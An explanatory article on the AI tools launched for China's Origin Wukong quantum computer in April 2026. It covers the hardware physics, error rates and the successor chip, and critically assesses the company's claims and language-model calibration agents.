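# Origin Wukong's AI tools: what China's 72-qubit quantum computer gained in April 2026

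## The April 2026 announcement and the terms needed to read it

Origin Wukong is a quantum computer in Hefei, China. Its chip computes with 72 superconducting qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, and people send it work through a cloud service. The Hefei company Origin Quantum built the machine and put it online on 6 January 2024. In April 2026 its developers announced that it had "initially" gained AI computing capabilities, and they launched two tools at the same time. Origin Brain is a language model that answers questions about quantum computing. QPanda3 Runtime MCP is a service that lets an AI assistant send jobs to the machine for its user.

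The announcement is easy to misread because "AI on a quantum computer" can mean at least four things. Only one of them involves an AI model running part of its own calculation on a quantum chip.

### What the developers announced

Origin Quantum posted the news on Monday 20 April 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese company launches 4th-generation superconducting quantum computer globally, marking new breakthrough* (2026). The date matches 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a Chinese weekly digest of technology news that paraphrased the company's post a day later. Science and Technology Daily carried the story on 21 April, and the state news agency Xinhua relayed it in English as *China's homegrown quantum computer gains AI capabilities* (2026). The Xinhua article says the machine has been "initially equipped" with AI computing capabilities, although its headline omits "initially".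 It describes this as a step from "usable" to "user-friendly" for Chinese quantum computing.

The benefits listed in the digest are that users can log in to Origin Quantum's cloud platform, learn about quantum computing faster and more intuitively, and use the real machine without needing so much expertise first. The Chinese wording, however, is odder than the English and could well lead a reader to picture AI as something fitted to the hardware. Word for word, the machine has "preliminarily formed" a capability to carry AI computation (初步形成搭载人工智能运算能力), and the verb for "carry" is the same one the digest uses for the chip mounted in the computer.

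Guo Guoping, whom Xinhua introduces as director of the laboratory behind the announcement, called the fusion of quantum computing and AI an important direction for the next computing revolution and said that it "provides a new path to break through traditional computing power bottlenecks". His claim about computing power goes beyond the purpose of the two tools, which is to make the machine easier to learn about and use. They can fully succeed at that without adding any computing power.

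The company and the laboratory also said this was the first time that China's own quantum computing power had joined the AI "application ecosystem" in a systematic way. Less than three weeks later, Origin Quantum put a successor online, the 180-qubit Origin Wukong-180. According to Global Times, the developer made the same claim about this launch and now described the step as one from "usable" to "practical and accessible". The two machines can hardly both be first, and neither Xinhua nor Global Times mentions a test that either had to pass to count as AI-capable, so the claim is probably best read as a slogan that the company attaches to its current product.

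### Who is speaking

Xinhua credits the April announcement to the Anhui Provincial Key Laboratory of Quantum Computing Chips, while Global Times and the Chinese digest credit it to Origin Quantum. The Anhui Quantum Computing Engineering Research Center also often comments on the machine, and the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) has ties to all three. Guo has a post or a history at each of the four, so following his career is the simplest way to see how they are related.

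Guo told 丁, 涂 and 张 of the Chinese-language Global Times that China's first quantum computing research group began in a disused classroom at USTC with one table and one chair. The six members took turns sitting until the chair collapsed, and then they stood. Guo is now deputy director of the Key Laboratory of Quantum Information, which bears the name of the Chinese Academy of Sciences but belongs to USTC. *量子人工智能* ("Quantum artificial intelligence"), a 2026 review by 杨, 蔡 and colleagues in *Acta Physica Sinica*, lists the laboratory as a USTC address.

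Origin Quantum grew out of that laboratory. According to 杨 (2026), in *本源量子完成30亿元融资*, a report on the company's latest fundraising, Guo Guoping founded it in 2017 with Guo Guangcan, a pioneer of quantum optics in China who is the company's chief scientific adviser. Guo Guoping is the company's chairman, according to Cheng and Zhu's *Nation's quantum computing rising* (2026), and also sits in China's national legislature. The company and the Academy's laboratory jointly created the engineering research centre, according to CGTN's *China Launches Third-generation Superconducting Quantum Computer* (2024). Guo Guoping directs both the centre and the provincial chip laboratory.

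These institutions are formally separate, but their statements about Origin Wukong come from one circle of people. When the machine went online in January 2024, the centre's deputy director, Kong Weicheng, explained its improved efficiency to the press. The Quantum Insider's *Chinese Firm Releases Open-Source Quantum Operating System For Public Download* reports that the centre also announced that Origin Quantum's operating system was available for public download. In June 2026 the centre and the provincial laboratory issued a joint statement about how much work the company's machines had done, which Global Times reported (Zhang 2026, *China’s homegrown ‘Origin Wukong’ superconducting quantum computer develops dual capabilities in computing*). Agreement between the laboratory and the company is therefore not independent confirmation. Xinhua relayed a Science and Technology Daily report of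 what the laboratory had said, which brought the claims to more readers but added no evidence. Neither Xinhua nor Global Times attributes any part of the April announcement to the university.

The company also has a commercial interest in how the news is received, since in September 2025 it began formal preparations for a stock-market listing. Its statements may still be true, and Guo has at times been frank about the machine's standing. At the 2024 launch, he told reporters there was still "quite a gap" between China and the world's leading quantum computing players.

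### Qubits, circuits and shots

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit can be in a weighted combination of the two, which physicists write as

|φ⟩ = α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, with |α|² + |β|² = 1.

The weights α and β are complex numbers called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and destroys the combination. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.6, the result is 0 in 64% of cases and 1 in 36%.

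丁 and colleagues compare a bit to a coin lying on a table and a qubit to a coin that is still spinning. The comparison conveys chance but leaves out what makes quantum computing useful, which is that amplitudes can be negative and can cancel. An operation on qubits is called a gate, and a common one, the Hadamard gate, shows how this cancellation works. It turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, an even mixture, and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, an even mixture with a minus sign. If a qubit starts at |0⟩ and goes through the gate once, measuring it is like tossing a fair coin. If it goes through a second time before being measured, the two contributions to |1⟩ have opposite signs and cancel, so the qubit returns to |0⟩ with certainty, whereas a second coin toss never undoes the first. A quantum algorithm arranges such cancellations so that wrong answers lose amplitude and right ones gain it.

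A quantum circuit is a sequence of gates, usually ending with a measurement. 杨 and colleagues divide its work into three stages: preparing the qubits in a known state, applying the gates, and measuring. The standard small example uses two qubits that both start at 0. A Hadamard gate on the first gives (|00⟩ + |10⟩)/√2. Then a CNOT gate, which flips the second qubit whenever the first is 1, gives (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Measuring both qubits now gives 00 half the time and 11 half the time. The qubits are entangled, which means that neither has a state that can be described without the other.

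Describing *n* qubits in general takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, which is about 4.7 × 10²¹ numbers for 72 qubits. One measurement of those qubits returns only 72 ordinary bits. Popular accounts of quantum computing tend to leave this out, which makes it sound as if the machine could output all of the amplitudes.

This is why users run the same circuit many times. Each run, called a shot, yields one string of bits. A thousand shots of the two-qubit circuit above would give roughly 500 each of 00 and 11. A real machine would also produce a few 01s and 10s because of errors in gates and measurements.

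Often the user needs only an average, not the individual strings. For example, a gate might rotate a qubit from |0⟩ by an adjustable angle θ, so that the chance of measuring 0 is cos²(θ/2). If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the average over infinitely many shots is the expectation value, which here equals cos θ. At 60° the chance of a 0 is 75%, so a thousand shots give about 750 zeros and 250 ones, for an estimate of (750 − 250)/1000 = 0.5. With a thousand shots, the estimate typically varies by about 0.03 from one batch to the next, and halving that variation takes four times as many shots. Because the expectation value changes smoothly with θ, a circuit can serve as part of a neural network.

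### Language models and fine-tuning

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Given "A qubit is the basic unit of a quantum", a good model assigns nearly all the probability to "computer". The model writes by picking a likely next piece, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Training means showing the model a vast amount of text and repeatedly adjusting the weights to make the pieces that came next more probable.

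Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of data. As an illustration, a general model might complete "A CNOT gate acts on" with "two qubits" 60% of the time, and 95% of the time after several rounds of training on a few thousand questions and answers about quantum circuits. Fine-tuning changes the values of the model's weights. The model still runs on the same conventional processors, so training it on material about quantum computers does not make it a quantum model.

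A language model can also use other programs. Its output is text, and the software around it can treat certain text as a request to a calendar, a search engine or a quantum computer's job queue. The Model Context Protocol, the "MCP" in the name of the second April tool, is an open standard for connecting models to outside programs this way.

### Four meanings of "AI on a quantum computer"

The mildest meaning is a language model that answers questions about quantum computing, such as Origin Brain. Xinhua describes it as a "quantum knowledge large model" for researchers, teachers and developers, meant to make learning and research in the field easier. A user could ask it what a CNOT gate does, and answering would not require any qubits.

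A language model can also operate the machine on a user's behalf, as with QPanda3 Runtime MCP. The quantum chip runs whatever circuit the user asked for, and the AI acts as a go-between. Origin Quantum's *QPanda3 Runtime MCP Server*, the project's public description page, lists what an assistant can do through it: look up the available quantum processors, submit sampling and estimation tasks, check on them, cancel them, and fetch the results. Sampling returns bit strings and estimation returns expectation values, the two kinds of output described above. Someone could ask in plain language for a thousand shots of the two-qubit entangling circuit and get the counts back, and the chip would run the same gates as if an expert had typed the program by hand.

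The most literal meaning of "AI computing capabilities" is a quantum circuit used as part of an AI model. The circuit's angles serve as weights, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. Origin Quantum has offered software for this for some time. VQNet's *Use pyQPanda3 quantum machine learning module*, part of the manual for the company's machine-learning library, gives an example of a circuit with three trainable angles. The circuit takes in rows of four numbers, outputs measurement probabilities for two of its qubits, and returns the slopes (gradients) needed for training. One version of this quantum layer runs on a simulator, an ordinary program that calculates what the circuit would output, with a default of 1,000 shots. Even a "quantum neural network" may therefore never run on a quantum chip, so one has to check where each experiment's circuit ran.

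The company had already reported doing this on the real machine. In April 2025, a year before the announcement, Science and Technology Daily wrote that Origin Quantum had fine-tuned a billion-parameter AI model on Origin Wukong. The Chinese government's information office published the story in English, and *国务院新闻办官网英文刊发“本源悟空”全球首次运行十亿参数级AI大模型微调任务* (2025), a repost on 网易, calls it a world first. If the machine was already helping to train a large model in 2025, it is hard to see what AI computing capability it "initially" gained a year later, unless the phrase refers to something else, such as tools for ordinary users.

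Finally, AI can help to calibrate the machine. Superconducting qubits drift, so engineers must keep retuning the signals that control them, a slow job that suits pattern-recognition software. *China leverages AI to make quantum computers more usable*, a commentary from MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China, describes Visage, a program in Origin Quantum's Tianji 4.0 control system that uses image recognition and deep learning to help debug superconducting chips automatically. 杨 and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment elsewhere in the field that went further, in which software tuned a semiconductor qubit entirely on its own in three days, where human experts would need weeks. AI in this sense runs on conventional computers and helps to maintain the quantum machine.

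杨 and colleagues divide their field into "AI for Quantum", which includes calibration, and "Quantum for AI", which includes a circuit inside an AI model. The April tools don't fit comfortably under either heading, because they are AI for people who use quantum computers and neither improve the hardware nor change how an AI model computes.

The April announcement covered a model that answers questions and a service that lets a model operate the machine. Xinhua and the Chinese digest present these as examples from a longer list of products, so the launch may have included others, though neither source names any. Neither source describes either tool as running an AI model on the quantum chip. Xinhua comes closest to describing quantum circuits inside AI when it says of future work that the team "is exploring" algorithms that combine quantum computing and AI for electric power, finance and industry.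 Guo's remark about computing bottlenecks also belongs with that future work, because a chatbot or a job-submission service can save people time, but only a quantum circuit that does part of an AI model's calculation better than a conventional chip could relieve a shortage of computing power.

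## How the machine works, from chip to cloud

A circuit sent to Origin Wukong waits in a queue, and software then translates it into the few operations the chip can perform. Electronics turn those operations into microwave pulses, which travel into a refrigerator and act on the qubits. The two-qubit entangling circuit from the previous section, which ideally gives half 00s and half 11s, is small enough to follow through each of these steps.

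### From the queue to the chip's own gates

Origin Quantum's *Quantum Cloud Computing*, the tutorial for the company's cloud service, uses this circuit as its example, with 3,000 shots. The user's program submits the circuit and immediately gets a job number, which the user can use to look up the job later. The job is first "queuing", then "waiting" for a machine, then "computing", and it ends as "finished" or "failed". A chip can drop off the list of available machines while engineers calibrate or service it.

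Each chip can perform only a few operations directly, its native gates. The tutorial's examples run on the machine's 180-qubit successor, which has two. RPhi turns one qubit through an angle θ about an axis with an adjustable direction φ:

R_φ(θ) = exp[−iθ(X cos φ + Y sin φ)/2],

where X and Y are the operators for two perpendicular axes. CZ acts on two neighbouring qubits. It flips the sign of the amplitude of |11⟩ and leaves the other three amplitudes alone. The 72-qubit chip has much the same repertoire. *Demonstrating a universal logical gate set in error-detecting surface codes* (2024), an error-correction experiment on that chip, lists half-turns and quarter-turns about one axis, rotations about the Z axis, and CZ.

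The CNOT gate in the user's circuit is missing from both lists, so the software has to build it from a CZ with a Hadamard gate on the second qubit before and after. Starting from |00⟩, Hadamards on both qubits give

(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2.

The CZ changes the last plus sign to a minus. Up to scale, a final Hadamard on the second qubit then turns |00⟩ + |01⟩ into |00⟩ and |10⟩ − |11⟩ into |11⟩. The result is (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, the entangled state the user wanted. A Hadamard becomes one quarter-turn pulse and a half-turn about Z. The half-turn needs no pulse of its own, because the control software can get the same effect by shifting the phase of every later pulse.

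The user's "qubit 0" and "qubit 1" are only labels, which the server has to assign to two neighbouring physical qubits. In a larger circuit some pairs will inevitably be apart, so the software has to move states across the chip with swap operations, each of which takes three CZ gates. The server also tries to shorten the circuit by cancelling redundant gates, but this isn't always safe. For *Noise threshold for learning with quantum memory*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on the 180-qubit machine through its cloud service in November 2026, with no co-author from the company. They switched the optimiser off after finding that it produced wrong circuits by cancelling gates across CZ gates.

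The tutorial lists gate times for the 180-qubit chip of 25 for single-qubit gates and 40 for two-qubit gates, evidently in nanoseconds. The entangling circuit therefore takes about 90 nanoseconds, and the gates for all 3,000 shots take about a quarter of a millisecond in total, a tiny fraction of the time a user waits.

### Superconducting qubits and tunable couplers

The qubits in Origin Wukong are transmons, superconducting circuits in which charge oscillates about five billion times a second. Quantum mechanics allows such a circuit only certain energies, and the two lowest serve as 0 and 1. In an ordinary oscillator the allowed energies are evenly spaced, so a pulse that lifts the circuit from 0 to 1 would also lift it from 1 to the next level, 2. A transmon's energies are unevenly spaced because it contains a Josephson junction, a thin insulating barrier through which pairs of electrons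 tunnel. *Vibe Calibration* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a 112-qubit chip in Beijing on which the step from 0 to 1 has a frequency of around 4 gigahertz and the step from 1 to 2 is about 200 megahertz lower. That difference is enough for a well-shaped pulse to drive one step and mostly miss the other.

Two junctions in a loop make a qubit's frequency adjustable, because a small current in a nearby wire changes the magnetic field through the loop. According to *Remote entanglement generation via enhanced quantum state transfer* (2025), each qubit on the 72-qubit chip has one line for the microwave pulses that rotate it, a second line to adjust its frequency, and its own resonator for readout. Qubits with a base frequency of about 5 gigahertz alternate with qubits at about 4.5, so that neighbours don't respond to each other's pulses. These frequencies come from *Data-driven Quantum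 Dynamical Embedding Method for Long-term Prediction on Near-term Quantum Computers* (2023), a study that used two of the chip's qubits to predict time series.

The chip arranges its 72 qubits in a grid of 6 by 12. Such a grid has 126 pairs of neighbours, and between each pair sits a coupler, which is itself a transmon but has only a frequency line. Its job is to switch the interaction between its two neighbours on and off. To a good approximation the strength of that interaction is

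g = g₁₂ + (g₁g₂/2)(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂).

Here g₁₂ is the strength of the direct coupling between the two qubits, g₁ and g₂ are the strengths of their couplings to the coupler, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the qubits' frequencies minus the coupler's. If the coupler's frequency is well above both, the second term is negative, and at one setting it exactly cancels the first, so the qubits do not interact. If the control electronics then lower the coupler's frequency, the second term grows in magnitude and the qubits interact. On Origin Wukong the coupling strength can range from 0 to 80 megahertz, and the CZ gate works at 50 megahertz.

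To make a CZ gate, the electronics usually hold the pair of qubits for a few tens of nanoseconds at a point where |11⟩ has the same energy as a state with two quanta in one qubit and none in the other. The amplitude of |11⟩ moves to that state and comes back with its sign reversed. If the timing is slightly off, some of the amplitude stays in a level that is neither 0 nor 1, an error called leakage. According to the 2024 error-correction paper, leakage and the loss of quantum states over time limit the chip's two-qubit gates.

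### Into the refrigerator and back

A quantum of energy at 5 gigahertz corresponds to a temperature of about 0.24 kelvin, so room-temperature surroundings would constantly knock a 5-gigahertz qubit between its energy levels. At 10 millikelvin, the chance that heat alone excites the qubit is, in theory, about 4 in 100 billion. The chip therefore hangs at the bottom of a dilution refrigerator, which reaches such temperatures by mixing two isotopes of helium.

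In *Large Language Model-Assisted Superconducting Qubit Experiments*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2026) describe the signal path in their laboratory at the University of Chicago. The machine in Hefei works on the same principle. A computer sends commands over a local network to instruments that generate microwave pulses and steady voltages. Cables carry these signals into the refrigerator, where they act on the circuit. A converter then turns the returning signal back into digital data.

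The wires that carry pulses from room temperature also carry noise. *Lifting connectivity bottlenecks in superconducting quantum processors via enriched native two-qubit gates* (2026) describes how a 105-qubit machine of the Zuchongzhi 3.0 type, a design from USTC, deals with this. The refrigerator has plates at 50 kelvin, at 4 kelvin and at several colder stages, and attenuators at each plate weaken both the signal and the noise from warmer stages. Filters on the coldest plate remove high frequencies. The signal leaving the chip is extremely faint, so one amplifier boosts it on the coldest plate and another at 4 kelvin, while one-way devices called circulators keep the amplifiers' noise from reaching the chip. The 72-qubit Wukong chip needs 270 control lines by the count above (two for each qubit and one for each coupler), plus wiring for readout.

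To read a qubit, the electronics send a weak tone to its resonator, whose frequency depends slightly on whether the qubit is in 0 or 1. On the Beijing chip, the resonator frequencies are near 7 gigahertz and the shift is about half a megahertz. The returning tone's phase differs between the two states, so repeated measurements form two clouds of points, and software assigns each new point to the nearer cloud. Errors occur where the clouds overlap or when a qubit in 1 drops to 0 before the measurement ends. For one qubit on the 72-qubit chip, the 2024 paper reports a 93.86% chance of reading a 0 correctly and an 88.72% chance of reading a 1 correctly.

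Service software can correct for such errors on average. On that qubit, a state that is always 0 should still read as 1 in about 6.1% of shots. If a batch of shots gives 9% ones, the corrected share is (0.09 − 0.0614)/(1 − 0.0614 − 0.1128), or about 3.5%. If by chance the batch gives only 5%, the same formula returns −1.4%. Discarding such negative probabilities would bias the average, because they balance batches that happen to give too many ones.

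Origin Quantum's service does throw them away, according to Chen and colleagues. In a test with nine pairs of qubits, its built-in correction made a joint signal look 39% larger than it should have been, and the excess disappeared when they used raw counts. The correction and the setting that returns probabilities are both on by default, so a user who changes nothing gets something like 0.4987 for 00 and 0.5013 for 11 instead of counts. The built-in correction probably does little harm for one or two qubits, and Chen and colleagues found that it agreed with their own correction for single pairs. Raw counts are the better choice for measuring correlations among many qubits.

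### What papers measured on the 72-qubit chip

The most useful figures for the chip come from the hardware descriptions in papers about experiments run on it. These descriptions give fidelities and coherence times. Coherence times measure how long a qubit keeps its state. T1 is the typical time a qubit takes to decay from 1 to 0. T2 is the time a superposition takes to lose the phase relation between its parts, which it needs for amplitudes to cancel.

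The time-series paper reports an average fidelity of 99.6% for single-qubit gates, which take 30 nanoseconds, and about 97% for CZ gates, which take 40. The two qubits used in the experiment had T1 times of 11.8 and 21.4 microseconds and T2 times of only 1.3 and 0.8 microseconds. Their CZ gate had an above-average fidelity of 98.35%, since the researchers could choose a good pair. The qubit whose readout figures appear above had a T1 of 12.2 microseconds, a T2 of 2.8 microseconds and a single-qubit gate error of 0.25%.

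Not all 72 qubits work. The 2024 paper reports 62 available qubits, and the 2025 entanglement paper reports 65. *Demonstrating Coherent Quantum Routers for Bucket-Brigade Quantum Random Access Memory* (2025), an experiment on a component for quantum memory, includes a map of the chip's malfunctioning qubits and couplers. The experiment used ten qubits chosen from the good regions. Faulty qubits and couplers are normal for research chips of this size, but they leave less room for a user who needs a long unbroken chain of neighbouring qubits.

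### Why one company page says 102 qubits

Origin Quantum's *Origin Wukong* (2025), a post on its cloud website, describes the machine's chip as "102-qubit", while the footer of the same page lists 72. The post opens with a disclaimer that its content comes from online sources and isn't an official position, so the discrepancy is probably a simple mistake.

A different way of counting could also explain the figure of 102, since the couplers are transmons too, but no obvious combination gives that number. The launch report that the Chinese Academy of Sciences reposted in 2024 gives a total of 198 qubits on the chip, which is 72 plus the 126 couplers.

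*Variational quantum simulation of many-body dissipative dynamics on a superconducting quantum processor* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Wukong" processor with 102 qubits. Guo Guoping and two other co-authors list Origin Quantum as an affiliation, so the count is probably reliable. The chip's average T1 of 33.44 microseconds and T2 of 6.93 microseconds are far longer than those in the earlier papers. Its single-qubit fidelity is 99.74%, but its two-qubit fidelity of 96.57% is no better than before. Most likely, the company had a second, larger chip running under the same name by 2025, and the blog post used that chip's qubit count. Xinhua's April 2026 report still describes the machine as having 72 qubits. Because "Wukong" can mean either chip, readers need the qubit count to tell which one a paper's performance figures describe.

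Liu and colleagues also used such hardware to simulate a chain of six interacting spins that loses energy to its surroundings. A conventional computer first found the best circuit angles. For each point on their graphs, they ran the circuit 50 times, with 20,000 shots per run, and plotted the run that came closest to the theory. The "excellent agreement" in the main graphs partly reflects this selection. The averages and spreads are in their supplement.

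### How errors add up

Even at 97% fidelity, errors accumulate quickly when a circuit uses many gates. If each two-qubit gate works with probability *p* and the gates fail independently, a circuit with 100 of them runs without any gate error with probability *p*¹⁰⁰. This is about 90% when *p* is 99.9%, and about 2% when *p* is 96%. The 72-qubit chip's average of about 97% gives about 5%, and the 96.57% that Liu and colleagues report gives about 3%.

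The chance of a run without errors falls to one half after about 690 gates at 99.9% fidelity, but after only 17 at 96%. Each swap takes three gates, so circuits with many swaps reach these counts quickly.

This calculation is rough. Fidelity is not the same as a success probability, and errors on real chips are not independent, because pulses meant for one qubit also disturb others. Some errors also do not affect the quantity a user wants to measure. But the calculation leaves out readout errors. If ten qubits were all as hard to read as the one with readout fidelities of 93.86% and 88.72%, the machine would report all ten bits correctly only about 40% of the time.

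Taking more shots reduces the random scatter of an average, but it does not correct the bias if errors have pulled that average towards zero. There are methods to estimate and remove the bias, but the number of shots they need grows steeply with the number of gates. Any quantum circuit inside an AI model therefore has to be small on this hardware, a few qubits wide and a few layers deep, and a conventional computer can easily simulate circuits of that size.

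### The successor, Origin Wukong-180

Origin Quantum put the next machine online on 9 May 2026, as Zhu (2026) reported in *Chinese company launches more powerful quantum computer*. The company says it developed all four main systems itself: the chip, the measurement and control electronics, the refrigerator with its shielding, and the operating system. According to Quantum Computing Report, a trade news site, the chip has 180 qubits and 251 couplers, with an average T1 of 40 microseconds and an average echo T2 of 20 microseconds.

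An echo measurement adds a pulse halfway through to cancel slow drifts in the qubit's frequency, so it usually gives a longer time than a plain T2 measurement on the same qubit. Some of the apparent gain over the older chips may come from this difference in method.

The new chip has 1.39 couplers per qubit, compared with 1.75 on the 72-qubit chip, so a qubit has 2.8 neighbours on average, down from 3.5. Quantum Computing Report nevertheless describes the ratio of couplers to qubits as high and says that it should make multi-qubit gates more reliable. Having fewer connections can reduce unwanted interactions, which may well be the purpose, but circuits will need more swaps.

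| | 72-qubit Wukong | 102-qubit Wukong | Wukong-180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couplers | 126 | – | 251 |
| T1 | 11.8–21.4 µs (three qubits) | 33.44 µs | 40 µs |
| T2 | 0.8–2.8 µs (three qubits) | 6.93 µs | 20 µs (echo) |
| Single-qubit gate fidelity | 99.6% | 99.74% | 99.90% |
| Two-qubit gate fidelity | about 97% | 96.57% | 99.90% (doubtful) |
| Readout fidelity | 93.86% for 0, 88.72% for 1 (one qubit) | – | 99.90% (doubtful) |

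The same report gives one figure, 99.90%, for single-qubit gates, two-qubit gates and readout. These are different physical processes that take different times, so their averages are unlikely to agree to the second decimal.

The coherence times allow a check. Even with perfect pulses, a two-qubit gate that lasts a time *t* loses fidelity of about

(4/5) · t · (1/(2T₁) + 1/T₂)

because the two qubits decay while it runs. With 40 nanoseconds, 40 microseconds and 20 microseconds this comes to 0.2%, which caps the average at 99.8%. The formula assumes that phase is lost at a steady rate, and over times this short the loss may be smaller. But even if it were zero, the decay from 1 to 0 would alone cost 0.08%, and all the imperfections of the pulses on 180 qubits would have to fit into the remaining 0.02%. For a single-qubit gate of 25 nanoseconds the limit is about 99.95%, so there 99.90% is quite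 believable.

Measurements by outside users also cast doubt on the 99.90% figures for readout and CZ gates. On a chain of four qubits, Chen and colleagues found raw readout errors of 0.7% to 8.8% for a 0 and 1.6% to 4.4% for a 1 over two days. A fidelity of 99.90% would mean an error of 0.1%. They also prepared an entangled pair, undid the preparation and measured, a sequence with two CZ gates. After correction for readout errors, the signal kept about 95% of its ideal strength. It should have kept more than 98% if every gate had reached 99.90%. These measurements cover only a few qubits in one week, so they cannot give the chip's average. Still, *High-Precision Calibration Workflow Achieves Above 99.9% CZ Gate Fidelity* (2026), published two months after the launch, presents that fidelity as an achievement even for a single pair of qubits on an 84-qubit chip. Most likely, someone copied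 the single-qubit figure into the other two places.

Among leading processors, Google's Willow and USTC's Zuchongzhi 3.0 each have 105 superconducting qubits, with average two-qubit gate fidelities of 99.67% and 99.62%. Quantinuum's Helios, which uses 98 trapped ions, reaches 99.92%. A hundred such gates would run without an error about 72% of the time on Willow, 68% on Zuchongzhi 3.0 and 92% on Helios, compared with 3% to 5% on the older Wukong chips. Wukong-180 has more qubits than any of the three, but its gate quality can't be compared with theirs until someone publishes a credible average two-qubit fidelity for it.

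### Why engineers must keep recalibrating

No two transmons are exactly alike, so engineers have to find the right pulses for each qubit by experiment. Xu and colleagues describe the usual sequence. First, a frequency sweep locates the readout resonator. A second sweep finds the qubit's own frequency and how it changes with the magnetic field. The engineers then drive the qubit with longer or stronger pulses and watch it swing between 0 and 1, which gives the pulse for an exact half-turn. Next, they separate the two readout clouds and measure T1. Finally, a Ramsey experiment, which lets a superposition evolve freely between two pulses, gives T2 and a more precise value for the frequency. Each step relies on the ones before it, so an early mistake spoils the later steps. Couplers and two-qubit gates then need their own calibration.

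Coherent Tech, a Beijing company, says that a 72-qubit chip, the size of Origin Wukong's, requires more than 3,000 experiments and about 1,000 parameters, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Quantum-AI Sector Grows to 23 Firms* (2026). The company says this work takes about two weeks by hand and under 72 hours with AI.

The measured values become outdated as temperatures shift, electronics drift, and microscopic defects near a qubit change state. On the Beijing chip, the median qubit frequency moved by 85 kilohertz in three days. That is only about two thousandths of a percent, but if the software still used the old value, a superposition left alone for one microsecond would pick up a phase error of 0.085 of a turn, or 31 degrees.

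Chen and colleagues chose twelve four-qubit chains on Wukong-180 because the machine's calibration data rated them well, but seven of the chains contained a faulty or badly calibrated qubit. The data did not change during the five days of their experiments, although by the third session one qubit had deteriorated so much that it read a 0 as a 1 in 47% of cases, which is close to random. Nine pairs of qubits that they had tested and picked themselves performed almost the same the next day, and the pairs did not noticeably disturb one another when all 18 qubits ran together. They advise testing the qubits directly before trusting the published ratings.

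### Tianji 4.0 and Origin Pilot

Tianji 4.0, one of two company products meant to make this work easier, is the electronics and software that generate the pulses and interpret the returning signals. The 72-qubit machine started in 2024 with the third generation of this system. MERICS says the fourth is an upgrade for that machine and can manage more than 500 qubits. According to MERICS, it should let ordinary engineers do tasks that used to need specialists, and it is forecast to shorten the research and development cycle by 30%. That would help the company build and tune chips faster, but it would not make a user's circuit run faster.

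MERICS also writes that the system continuously reads error signals and corrects qubits before they lose their information. This sounds like full error correction, which requires measuring some qubits in the middle of a computation and reacting at once. Wukong-180's cloud service rejected a test circuit of that kind from Chen and colleagues because it does not allow a program to measure the same qubit twice. For cloud users, the benefit of Tianji is therefore probably better tuning between runs.

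The AI in Tianji 4.0 is Visage. Image recognition suits its task because many calibration measurements produce pictures. A frequency sweep against magnetic field, for example, shows the qubit as a bright curve on a noisy background, and a person or program has to trace that curve. But MERICS gives no test results for Visage, such as how many qubits it tuned without help or how often it was wrong, though both figures exist for comparable systems elsewhere.

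Origin Pilot, also called Origin Sinan, is the operating system. Origin Quantum launched it in 2021 and opened it for public download in February 2026. According to The Quantum Insider, it schedules tasks, runs several users' jobs on different parts of a chip at the same time, and calibrates qubits automatically. It also works with other kinds of hardware, such as trapped ions and neutral atoms. The time-series experiment on the 72-qubit chip used it to compile circuits.

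The developer calls Origin Pilot an integrated "quantum-classical-intelligent" operating system. Of the functions listed, only automatic calibration might involve AI, but laboratories have long calibrated qubits without it, using scripts that run a fixed series of measurements and fit curves to the results. Neither The Quantum Insider nor Quantum Computing Report mentions a learned model in the system, so for now "intelligent" seems to be branding rather than a description of any known component.

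### Language models that calibrate chips

Two groups elsewhere published detailed tests of language models at this work in 2026. Xu and colleagues, most of them at institutes in Beijing, wanted to capture what experienced engineers know but rarely write down, such as what to try when a signal looks odd. They started with a single qubit. A human expert checked every step, and the model condensed the approved procedures into reusable "Skills". Each Skill is a decision tree with measurement commands, numerical tests for accepting a result, and rules for going back when a result fails. For example, a fitted curve must explain more than 90% of the variation in the data before the system saves the new value. On a 16-qubit chip, the agent then worked alone and called an expert only for unfamiliar errors, and the group added the solutions to the Skills. In the final stage, the agent worked on the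 112-qubit chip, using a version of the open Qwen model fine-tuned on records of earlier sessions.

The agent calibrated 108 of the 112 qubits in 4.7 hours. The group estimates that an expert would need 18 to 24 hours, which would make the agent four to five times as fast. The group also timed an expert on 16 randomly chosen qubits. The expert took 3.8 hours and the agent took 0.6, and their results agreed on 14 of the qubits. The group reports no human intervention, although the 4.7 hours include time for people to reconnect cables.

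The agent's calibration was faster than the expert's but somewhat worse. The median T1 was nearly the same for both, but the median T2 was 7.9 microseconds after the agent's calibration and 14.4 after the expert's. The expert had tuned each qubit to its sweet spot, the magnetic field at which small fluctuations barely change its frequency, and the agent had only come close. Xu and colleagues rightly attribute the difference to the choice of operating point and not to a defect in the chip. But finding the sweet spot is part of calibration, and a user would get qubits that hold their phase for about half as long. In the 16-qubit comparison, the difference in T2 was not statistically significant, so the problem may not affect every run.

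The agent also covered only single qubits. The paper leaves two-qubit gates, the weak point of the Wukong chips, to future work, along with refined single-qubit gates and the correction of interference between neighbouring qubits.

Li and colleagues built a more general assistant called HAL, which runs on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. One part of it plans the next step in words, another writes the Python code for that step, and a third runs the code and returns a short message such as "Found 4 resonators". The planner reads these messages instead of long columns of raw numbers, which language models handle badly. HAL looks up the manuals it needs and writes new code each time. The group gave it no fixed set of tools, arguing that equipment and procedures in a research laboratory change too often.

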